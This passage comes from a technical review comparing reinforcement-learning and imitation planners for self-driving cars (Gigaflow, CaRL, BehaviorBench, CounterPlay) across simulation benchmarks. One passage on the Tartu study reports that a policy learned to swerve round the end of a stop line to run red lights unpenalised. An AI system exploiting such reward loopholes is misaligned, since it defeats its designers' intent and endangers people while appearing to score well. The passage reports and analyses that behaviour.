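| Progress compared with the human driver | 83% | 50% |
| **Reactive traffic** | | |
| Score | 70.3 | 50.0 |
| Scenes without an at-fault collision | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| Progress compared with the human driver | 84% | 53% |

The imitation planners Diffusion Planner and PlanTF scored between 34 and 49. CaRL's large lead over PDM-Closed comes from progress. In a third of the scenes, PDM-Closed covered less than 20% of the human's distance and therefore scored zero. CaRL had as many at-fault collisions as PDM-Closed in replayed traffic and more in reactive traffic, although the paper's abstract also credits it with higher safety. A car that hardly moves has fewer chances to hit anything, so collisions per distance driven are a fairer comparison. By that rough measure, CaRL collided about 40% less than PDM-Closed in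 replayed traffic and equally often in reactive traffic. Both planners caused a collision in at least one in ten of the 15-second scenes.

The second part of the benchmark tests how well planners recover from small errors. Canevaro and colleagues added random disturbances to the car's acceleration and steering that lasted long enough to push it off course, as a crosswind might. At the strongest setting, with replayed traffic on Val14, CaRL's score fell from 93.9 to 87.1, PDM-Closed's from 92.8 to 70.5, and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9. In one example, Diffusion Planner slowly drifted out of its lane into oncoming traffic.

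This is some of the best evidence for reinforcement learning in these benchmarks, and it fits the expectation that a policy trained on its own errors recovers from them better than one trained on human driving. But CaRL was the only reinforcement learning planner in the comparison, and Canevaro and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effects of its reward, closed-loop training and flexibility.

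### Waymo's results by difficulty

An average over mostly easy scenes can hide large differences in the hard ones. To address this, researchers at Waymo and Google grouped the test scenes in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) by how likely a collision was. They trained their policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving.

One study compared imitation alone with imitation combined with reinforcement learning. The combined method rewards the policy for matching the human driver's actions and penalises it for collisions and for leaving the road. Imitation keeps the driving human-like, and the policy learns from the penalties about dangers that rarely appear in the recordings.

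Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%.

A single average could easily hide an improvement of that size. Suppose 90% of test scenes are easy, and a policy fails in 1% of the easy scenes and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 2.9%. If a new training method cuts failures in the hard scenes by 38%, the overall rate falls to 2.1%. That is a gain of less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, and a planner might gain as much on nuPlan by driving a little faster or more smoothly in the easy scenes.

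nuPlan has a harder set of its own, called Test14-hard, with 272 scenes. According to *DriveZero*, Diffusion Planner scores 89.2 on a random selection of scenes and 76.0 on the hard set, in replayed traffic. DriveRL scores 94.5 and 90.0, so its lead grows from 5 points to 14. PDM-Closed drops from 90.1 to 65.1, but that comparison is unfair, because the set's designers picked scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly. The recorded human drives also drop, from 94.0 to 86.0, which suggests that some of these scenes are hard because of flaws in the simulation.

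## Gigaflow: 17.5 simulated years between incidents

Gigaflow, a self-play system that researchers at Apple published in February 2025, learned to drive without any recordings or real maps, but it outscored the best earlier planners on three benchmarks. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Gigaflow's cars drove for an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents in a long simulation.

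### One network drives everyone

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world is a stretched, sheared or mirrored copy of one of eight CARLA maps, with 1 to 150 road users at random positions. The smallest map has 4 km of lanes, so 150 road users would average one every 27 m. Each has to reach a random destination, sometimes through a few waypoints. Jams, merges and blocked junctions arise because so many vehicles are heading to different places, and nobody scripts any hazards.

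The same policy controls every road user, from those the size of a pedestrian to those the size of a 7 m lorry. The policy receives the vehicle's own speed, size and handling; the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights; and the positions, sizes and velocities of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, it picks one of 12 changes to the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration.

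PPO trains the policy on the combined experience of all the road users. Most of that experience is uneventful driving in which the value function already predicts the rewards well, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy has little to learn from it. Gigaflow discards these steps, about 80% of the total, which makes training 2.3 times as fast. A full run simulates 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs less than $8,000, based on the paper's estimate of under $5 per million km.

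Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, cars in the lane farthest from the open lane often failed to get through, but after 90 million km every car got through reliably.

### Reward weights as an input

If every car had the same reward as well as the same policy, they would all drive alike. Gigaflow therefore gives each road user its own reward weights at the start of an episode. The penalty for a collision, for example, is

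$$\alpha + 0.1\,v$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most cautious one 4 points, while reaching a waypoint or destination earns 1 point. Other random weights determine how much a driver minds running a red light, braking harshly, leaving the road or driving against the traffic.

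The policy receives its own reward weights as inputs, a method known as *reward conditioning*. This lets one network learn a range of driving styles, and engineers can choose one by setting the inputs, without retraining. No driver sees the others' weights, so each has to allow for the possibility that a car approaching a junction will run a red light. Gigaflow makes traffic even less predictable by occasionally preventing up to 5% of road users from seeing other vehicles and by making up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

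Even the most cautious setting is lenient by the standards of the reward audit, because the reward for reaching four goals offsets the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s. Yet cars with that setting drove millions of kilometres between crashes in the long simulation. This supports the argument that a lenient reward does not necessarily produce a reckless driver, at least in the traffic the policy trained in.

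Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because even a law-abiding driver might earn more reward by running a long one. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by about 18%. The researchers found that the trained policy still waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

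### Scores on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy *zero-shot* on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, meaning without further training for each benchmark. All the planners in the comparison are privileged.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 92 | 83 |
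| nuPlan, Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA figures are driving scores. The 92 on longest6 isn't comparable with CaRL's 64 on longest6 v2, because longest6 is the earlier version of the benchmark. The lead on the LAV routes is uncertain because the rival's score varied by 9 points between runs.

Gigaflow's policy trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, though not on CARLA's scripted hazards or vehicle physics, so its CARLA results are less "zero-shot" than its others. The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads.

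Waymax has no overall score, so the Apple team made one. It multiplies the share of scenes with no collision or road departure by the distance driven as a percentage of the human driver's, capped at 100%. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07, slightly less than Gigaflow. As in nuPlan, some of the human drives register a collision. The rate is 0.61%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. At rates this low, errors in the recordings and the simulation can easily determine which score is higher.

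### Sorting the collisions by hand

The team reviewed all the remaining collisions to see how many were Gigaflow's fault. In nuPlan, there were 15 in 1,118 scenes, and the team attributed none of them to the policy. In nine, another road user appeared inside the car's outline because of a bad starting position or sensor noise. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stationary or trying to get out of the way. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

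In Waymax, there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes:

| Cause, according to the Apple team | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable behaviour by an IDM car, such as swerving into the tested car | 104 | 55.6% |
| The scene began with a collision, usually with a pedestrian | 78 | 41.7% |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision | 5 | 2.7% |

This kind of sorting can show that a benchmark contains impossible scenes. If two outlines overlap before the planner makes its first decision, no planner could have prevented the overlap. Anyone can check this in the team's released videos. The finding also fits what Hallgarten and colleagues saw in PDM-Closed's worst nuPlan scenes. A planner that scores 93.8 may have little left to gain on Val14.

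Showing that a collision during the drive was unavoidable is much harder. When another car swerves into the lane, the policy may be unable to avoid a crash in the last second, but a driver who had kept a larger gap five seconds earlier might have avoided it. The people who built the policy also made these judgements, and the paper describes no independent raters or written criteria. A stronger test would run several other planners through the same 104 scenes, because a collision that none of them avoided is more likely to have been unavoidable.

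The verdict also depends on the planner's purpose. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they wanted a defensive driver that doesn't rely on others to cooperate and that ideally avoids collisions even when other vehicles manoeuvre erratically. By that standard, the two crashes with red-light runners are failures, whoever was to blame. Under nuPlan's own rules, Gigaflow's average score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.4, which corresponds to at-fault collisions in about 18 scenes. That is more than the 15 collisions the team sorted, presumably because the score averages several test runs.

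The review also covers only collisions, so it removes crashes that the simulator caused but misses those it prevented. If an IDM car's instant braking prevents a crash with Gigaflow, the scene counts as a success and nobody reviews it.

Even the five at-fault collisions are a lot for so little driving. The Waymax scenes last eight seconds each and 98 hours in total, so there was one at-fault collision about every 20 hours. Each scene covers less than 100 m, according to the paper, so there was at least one every 880 km or so. In the long simulation, the same network drove over 3 million km between incidents of any kind. Waymax scenes may contain more conflicts per kilometre than ordinary driving, but the differences in traffic and test settings probably explain much of the gap.

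### How the 3 million km test worked

For the long simulation, the Apple team changed many of the training settings:

| Setting | Training | Long simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Collision weight $\alpha$ | Random, 0 to 3 | 3 for everyone |
| Red-light weight | Random, 0 to 1 | 1 for everyone |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Random noise in vehicle movement | Yes | No |
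| Traffic lights | Random timings, some lights missing | CARLA's default system |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Vehicle size as the policy sees it | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |

Each change has a sensible purpose. At the top speed of 20 m/s, a car covers 6 m between decisions in training but only 1.3 m in the long simulation, so it can correct a mistake sooner. The extra 10 cm gives every car a safety margin. But together the changes make the traffic in the long simulation much calmer than in training. It is also slow, averaging just under 20 km/h (3 million km in 17.5 years of non-stop driving).

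The most important change in Gigaflow's long simulation is probably that every driver is cautious. A smaller self-play system, which Sisask trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, gives an idea of how much this matters. Like Gigaflow, it gives each car a random collision weight, in this case between 0 and 1. In 49% of the collisions late in training, at least one of the cars had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% if the weight made no difference. The other car's weight mattered little, so a careful driver could not fully make up for a careless one.

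The cars also share one policy, so they can develop habits that work only among themselves. If the policy has learned that the car on the left goes first when two cars meet at a narrow gap, both cars follow that rule and neither has to slow down much. A human driver who doesn't know the rule might go at the same moment. Random reward weights make such habits less reliable during training, but the long simulation gave all the cars the same weights. Wu and colleagues, who built TerraZero, warn that pure self-play can settle into perfectly symmetrical behaviour, and they add rule-based cars to the training traffic to prevent this. The BehaviorBench tests in the next section examine less obvious ways a policy may depend on its training traffic.

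Gigaflow's traffic only partly resembles human traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated road users reproduce the behaviour in Waymo's recordings. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drives and 0.50 for a policy that keeps every road user still. On speed alone, Gigaflow scored 0.26 and the recorded drives scored 0.56. A different policy controlled the pedestrians in this test, using a simple rule to stop when a collision was imminent.

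The team improved the simulator along with the policy. Crashes became so rare in training that programming errors caused a large share of the remaining ones. The team repeatedly watched videos of crashes, separated the policy's mistakes from the simulator's, fixed the software and trained again. Some cars had "left the road" by crossing a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide. Fixing such errors was necessary to measure a rate of one incident in 3 million km, but it also means that the simulator contains only the problems its designers chose to include.

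None of those problems involve perception, because Gigaflow is a privileged planner. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) have begun to add perception in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained a teacher on exact positions, much as in Gigaflow. They then trained a second network to copy the teacher from simple computer-drawn images that show vehicles as boxes, and adapted its perception to real camera images. On HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, the resulting planner averaged 38.5 out of 100, the best score in their comparison and just ahead of the 38.1 for a planner trained on human driving. On the most extreme scenes, it scored 21.6, while another planner trained on human driving scored 32.5. HUGSIM's scale differs from those of the other benchmarks, but self-play evidently doesn't produce near-perfect driving when the planner has to work from camera images.

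### Two human crash rates

For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's distance between incidents is 3.6 times the US figure and about 120 times the San Francisco figure.

| | Gigaflow, long simulation | United States, 2021 | San Francisco ride-hail drivers, 2016–2018 |
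|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per event | Over 3 million km | 829,000 km | 24,800 km |
| What counts | Any contact between vehicles, or leaving the road | Crashes reported to the police | Any crash, including minor ones |
| Roads | Simulated towns | All public roads | City streets, without some faster roads |
| Other traffic | Cautious copies of the same policy | Everyone on the road | Everyone on the road |

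The national rate comes from Stewart (2023), *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021*, a US government report that estimates 6.10 million police-reported crashes over 3,140 billion miles, or one every 515,000 miles. The San Francisco rate comes from a study of 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail drivers in cars with instruments that recorded crashes. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute led the study with support from General Motors and its driverless-taxi company, Cruise. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the rate as one crash per 15,414 miles.

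The two rates differ by a factor of 33, but this is weak evidence of how well San Franciscans drive. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data include only police-reported crashes, which tend to be more serious, and that crash rates differ between motorways and city streets. The instruments in San Francisco also picked up bumps that nobody would report. If the count includes only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, Cruise puts the rate at one per 85,027 miles, or 137,000 km. Narrowing the definition of a crash therefore increases the distance between crashes by a factor of more than five for the same drivers on the same streets.

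Two differences make Gigaflow's record look worse than it would in a fair comparison. Gigaflow counts even the slightest touch, which police statistics mostly leave out. Its figure is also the distance one car covers between incidents, whereas the national figure of 829,000 km counts each crash once, although most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Cruise quotes an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, so the average vehicle goes about 460,000 km between police-reported crashes.

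The other differences favour Gigaflow by an unknown amount. Human drivers in San Francisco deal with double-parked vans, fog, drunk drivers, cyclists who ignore signals, and their own tiredness. In the simulation, 50 careful drivers with the same habits share a road where nothing breaks down and nobody misjudges a distance. There is no way to convert 3 million km in the simulation into an equivalent distance in San Francisco. The section on rare crashes covers how much driving it takes to establish such a rate at all.

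Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result as the first demonstration of simulated traffic that runs reliably for a long time, and the result supports that claim well. They don't claim that their policy drives more safely than people, and they write that claims about the physical world will have to wait until the policy can transfer to it. In the same month, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) cited the same two human rates in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* and judged that the best reinforcement learning agents were still far from matching them. The two papers share a co-author, Eugene Vinitsky.

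### A similar system in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and two colleagues at the University of Tartu described their attempt to build a system like Gigaflow that could eventually drive a real car in their city. They used PufferDrive, a fast open-source simulator, and tried two kinds of network. Deep Sets is similar to Gigaflow's network, and the Transformer is the type used in most language models.

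| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completion | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The study didn't replicate Gigaflow exactly, and any of the differences could explain part of the gap, so the low scores don't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets network on 630, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Both trained on a map of Tartu, so CARLA's towns were new to them. Sisask also included no penalty for crossing a stop line without stopping, because Tartu's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs and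 the team did not want the car to stop at every yield sign.

The scores also make the Transformer look more dangerous, compared with Gigaflow, than it was. Over three sets of CARLA routes, it collided with other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did. Running red lights lowered its score the most, with each violation cutting the driving score by 30%.

Sisask's team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car had to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, about 16 violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. CARLA gives all three groups the same penalty, though only the last involved obvious danger.

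The team also inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84% were probably due to a difference in how training and CARLA define a violation. In training, the policy lost points if the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole. The simulated stop line extended only across the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and run the red light without a penalty. On a real road, this would risk a head-on collision as well as a crash in the junction. People discovered the problem because CARLA has its own definition of a red-light violation and they then watched the recordings. The total reward would not have revealed it, since the manoeuvre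 avoids the penalty. Sisask suggests an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

It is unclear why Gigaflow didn't learn the same trick. It committed almost no red-light violations, although Sisask believes its traffic lights and reward worked in much the same way. The Gigaflow paper also describes the reward inconsistently. The main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed list in the appendix has no such penalty, only one for crossing a stop line at a red light.

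The Tartu team also sorted failures by hand, with worse results than Apple's. On Waymax, the Transformer had a collision in 2.2% of scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate. The team examined 56 failures, including departures from the road, and found that the policy caused about 70% of them by driving too close to the road edge, leaving too little room when passing or hitting a braking car. In 20%, another vehicle had appeared in front of the car or overlapping it.

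Another test showed how self-play can produce safe driving that breaks the rules of the road. The team set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and one on a side road with a stop line. Both cars ran the Transformer policy, and they would have collided if neither had changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case, so the stop line had almost no effect on which car went first. Human drivers on either road would expect the main-road car to go first.

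The policy also often failed to stop for pedestrians at a crossing. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove past in front of them in 15%, and drove past behind them in 71%.

Sisask concludes that the policies still crash and leave the road too often for real traffic. The team plans to try larger networks, longer training and rewards that reflect the traffic code more closely, possibly combined with recordings of human drivers. Before the policy can drive the car in Tartu, it will also have to learn to handle hidden road users and detection errors, because in all these tests it received the exact positions of other road users.

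## BehaviorBench: the same planner tested in different traffic

A self-play policy learns among copies of itself, so testing it among those copies can't show how it would cope with drivers who behave differently. In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues at the University of Freiburg, Bosch, New York University and Coburg University of Applied Sciences released BehaviorBench to test this. It runs each planner through the same scenes eight times, with a different kind of traffic each time.

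### Simulator, scenes and score

BehaviorBench runs on PufferDrive, the open-source simulator that the Tartu team also used. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *PufferDrive 2.0* that the simulator trains policies at about 320,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, compared with 2,000 for an early simulator of the same type. Training a policy that reaches its goal in 80% of attempts takes about 4 minutes instead of 48 hours. Distelzweig and colleagues used eight processors to train each of their policies for 100 billion steps, or about 317 years of driving, in 20 hours.

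The scenes come from Waymo's recordings and last about nine seconds. The tested car starts where a recorded car was and has to reach a goal taken from the recording. All planners are privileged. One set, Random1k, contains 1,000 scenes drawn at random. The other, Interactive1k, contains the 1,000 scenes with the highest interactivity score:

$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

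Each $c_i$ measures one source of difficulty, $\tau_i$ is the value at which that source gets its full score, and $w_i$ is its weight. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if the car has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

| Source of difficulty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded paths cross the tested car's path | 0.30 |
| Time steps with a time to collision below 3 seconds | 0.20 |
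| Braking and accelerating near other road users | 0.15 |
| Steering changes near other road users | 0.15 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 |

Four crossing paths earn full marks in the top row, so a left turn across two other vehicles' paths scores 0.15 there. The selection depends only on the recordings, so it doesn't target one planner's weaknesses, unlike nuPlan's Test14-hard, which targets those of PDM-Closed.

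The score for a scene is

$$100\,(1-A)(1-O)\,G\,(0.2\,C + 0.5\,L + 0.3\,M)$$

$A$ is 1 after an at-fault collision, $O$ is 1 if the car leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches the goal. The other terms range from 0 to 1. $C$ measures comfort, $L$ is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and $M$ falls from 1 when the car stays on the lane's centre line to 0 when it averages 2 m away.

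A car that runs out of time scores zero, just like a car that crashes. This penalizes hesitation much more heavily than in nuPlan, where a slow car can still score well.

### Eight kinds of traffic

| Traffic | What controls the other vehicles | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Recorded movements, with no reactions | 0.80 |
| SMART | A network trained on Waymo's recordings to predict the next half-second of movement | 0.74 |
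| Normal | A self-play policy with Gigaflow-style reward weights as inputs, set to moderate values | 0.68 |
| Aggressive | The same policy with a low collision penalty and a high speed limit at the goal | 0.67 |
| Mixed | The same policy, with all three styles in one scene | 0.67 |
| IDM | The Intelligent Driver Model | 0.67 |
| Cautious | The same policy with a low speed limit at the goal | 0.65 |
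| PPO | A self-play policy with a simple fixed reward | 0.64 |

The realism figures are for Interactive1k and use the scoring of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which the recorded drives score 0.80. *nuPlan-R* (2025) also replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned drivers that react to the tested car, but BehaviorBench has the advantage of comparing several kinds of traffic in the same scenes.

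### Crash rates outside the training traffic

In the main experiment, Distelzweig and colleagues saved versions of a self-play policy throughout its 100 billion training steps and tested each one on Interactive1k. The policy had almost no at-fault collisions when driving among copies of itself. In IDM traffic, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily as training went on. When the team repeated the experiment with a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane keeping, the gap between the two kinds of traffic was larger.

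The next table compares the fully trained policy, called PPO after its training algorithm, with the rule-based PDM-Closed on Interactive1k. PPO was trained with the simple reward, which covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road.

| Traffic | PPO: score | PPO: goal reached | PPO: at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed: score | PDM-Closed: goal reached | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
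| PPO | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 29.1 | 30.6% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 34.0 | 35.2% | 0.6% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 88.8% | 3.4% | 29.6 | 30.4% | 0.7% |
| Mixed | 51.5 | 86.8% | 3.1% | 24.6 | 25.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 81.5% | 4.6% | 30.4 | 31.3% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 24.0 | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 76.0% | 5.9% | 16.5 | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Replayed | 38.8 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 20.6 | 21.2% | 3.1% |

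Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy has overfitted to its training traffic, meaning that it has learned behaviour that works only there. The figures support this, but PPO traffic is also easier for other planners. PDM-Closed never trained in any of this traffic, yet its at-fault rate is about twice as high among IDM cars as among PPO cars. When SMART drives the tested car, the at-fault rate rises fourfold, from 3.5% to 14.3%, compared with eightfold for the PPO policy. Part of the PPO policy's increase probably comes from the surrounding cars being worse at avoiding crashes, and the rest from behaviour that no longer works.

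The 21.2% in replayed traffic is harder to interpret. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports that replay produces many collisions once the tested car departs from the recording, and that learned traffic models produce far fewer. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights. The recorded drivers obeyed lights that the planner can't see, so it may drive into cross traffic that had a green light. The result in SMART traffic is better evidence, because SMART's cars react and are the most realistic of the reactive traffic. There the PPO policy has at-fault collisions in 4.6% of scenes, about nine times its rate among its own copies.

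Sisask saw a similar weakness in the Tartu policy, which got stuck in 17% of its CARLA runs. In some of those runs, the policy's car had pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The policy's car and the oncoming one braked in time, but neither then made way for the other. Sisask's team concludes that its policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

### Higher scores without fewer crashes

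On the interactive scenes, the PPO policy outscores PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic because it reaches the goal two to four times as often. PDM-Closed can't change lanes and often waits. The PPO policy also causes more collisions than PDM-Closed, except when copies of the PPO policy drive the other cars.

On the random scenes, PDM-Closed scores higher in all eight kinds of traffic, but the difference has little to do with safety either. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scores 63.7 and the PPO policy 58.8. Their at-fault rates are almost equal (1.2% for PDM-Closed, 1.4% for the PPO policy), and the PPO policy reaches the goal in more scenes (92% compared with 68%). The PPO policy loses points for rough driving. Its average comfort score is 26 out of 100, compared with 89 for PDM-Closed, and it keeps less closely to its lane.

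Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a PPO policy on nuPlan's maps. It scored 67 on Val14, far below PDM-Closed's 92, but both scored 42 on the harder interPlan scenes. CaRL and Gigaflow, which also use reinforcement learning, both scored above 90 on Val14 in the same reactive traffic, so the new policy's low score there doesn't show that reinforcement learning does badly on that test. The new policy had a much simpler reward, with no terms for comfort or safe distances, and a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's.

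The experiment also doesn't show that Gigaflow overfits. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with producing robust policies, but they did not test Gigaflow itself, which is closed-source. The closest available check is in *CounterPlay* (2026), where Wei, Wu and colleagues trained a policy with random reward weights for 100 billion steps and ran it on Interactive1k. In replayed traffic, it scored 55.7, which is 17 points more than the simple PPO policy. It scored only 49.0 in IDM traffic, compared with 66.8 in PPO traffic. Of the two unfamiliar kinds of traffic, random weights therefore helped a great deal in replayed traffic and very little in IDM traffic, though this policy had only a small fraction of Gigaflow's training.

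### A rule-based planner with a learned fallback

Since PDM-Closed is careful but gets stuck, and the PPO policy is bold but rough, Distelzweig and colleagues combined them. At each step, the hybrid planner does the following:

1. PDM-Closed generates and scores its usual 15 candidate paths.
2. If at least one scores above zero, the car follows the best of them.
3. If every candidate would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the PPO policy proposes its eight most likely actions.
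4. The planner simulates each action for one second, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction, and takes the one with the best score.

The hybrid scores higher than both of its components in 15 of the 16 combinations of scene set and traffic. In the other combination, interactive scenes with PPO traffic, it scores 0.2 points lower than the PPO policy. Averaged over the eight kinds of traffic, the hybrid scores 54 on the interactive scenes, compared with 50 for PPO and 26 for PDM-Closed. On the random scenes, it averages 67, compared with 59 for PPO and 62 for PDM-Closed.

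On the interactive scenes, the hybrid's at-fault rate is 0.5% in IDM traffic, lower than either component's, but still 14.6% in replayed traffic. Looking more than one second ahead lowers the score on these scenes, probably because the planner's predictions don't account for how other drivers would respond to it. The hybrid has an advantage in this test because it chooses its fallback actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula. On nuPlan, where the simulator was too slow for that step, it scored 92.5 on Val14 and 43.2 on interPlan, within two points of PDM-Closed on both.

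### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to stop self-play from drifting into habits that human drivers don't share. They first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, made up of 200 nine-second recordings. They then trained a new policy by self-play while penalising it for differing from the imitator. Training minimises

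$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities $\pi$ are from the imitator's, $\tau$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The penalty applies in the situations the policy gets itself into, including ones that no human driver in the data ever faced. The imitator itself drives badly, completing only 37% of replayed scenes without a collision or leaving the road, but the policy learns from self-play to correct many of its mistakes.

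Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic:

| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Goal reached with no collision or road departure | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The paper's main result is the large drop in at-fault collisions. But the policy with human data also left the road more often, so the share of trips with neither failure hardly changed.

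The remaining collisions were much milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the crash changed the tested car's speed. With self-play alone, the change exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h) in 23% of at-fault collisions, or about 50 crashes in 10,000 scenes. With human data, it did so in 2%, or about one crash in 10,000 scenes. Slower driving may explain part of this, since the average episode lasted 6.4 seconds with human data and 3.8 seconds without.

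The method helps less in IDM traffic, which reacts to the planner, than in replayed traffic. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, training with 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in IDM traffic. With three hours of human driving, the IDM figure was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% with none. The variety of training scenes mattered far more. With self-play alone, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the at-fault rate in IDM traffic from 42.8% to 3.8%.

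At-fault collision rates also vary between studies. On random scenes with replayed traffic, BehaviorBench's PPO policy had at-fault collisions in 9.5% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone here. Both teams used PufferDrive and simple rewards, but their vehicle models, penalties and rules for assigning fault differ, and neither paper explains the gap.

### SPACeR's human-like traffic

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) guides training with a much stronger model of human driving. Its system, SPACeR, uses a version of SMART to estimate how likely a human would be to take each action, and rewards self-play drivers for likely ones. It also penalises differences between the drivers' action probabilities and SMART's. This penalty contributed most of the improvement.

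SPACeR raised the realism score of simulated vehicles from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast. SPACeR could therefore supply fast, fairly human-like traffic for testing other planners.

However, a more realistic traffic model doesn't necessarily react better. *ReactSim-Bench* found that one traffic model matched recorded driving less closely than another but had fewer collisions when the tested car departed from the recording. Chang and colleagues also criticise the realism score they used. In one scene, it penalised SPACeR's car for driving straight on, legally and safely, where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

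### Learning from failed attempts

CounterPlay, from September 2026, targets the situations that a self-play policy keeps failing. Wei and colleagues started with their policy with random reward weights. On Interactive1k, it ran out of time in 23% of tests and caused a collision in about 4%. To correct such failures, CounterPlay does the following during training:

1. It returns to a moment before the failure, chosen from the policy's own estimates of how well the drive was going.
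2. It retries from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, by changing the reward weights that the policy receives as inputs.
3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that wouldn't have done so anyway, or does so sooner.
4. It repeats the best retry with new random choices, to rule out luck.
5. It trains the policy to drive that way in its normal style.

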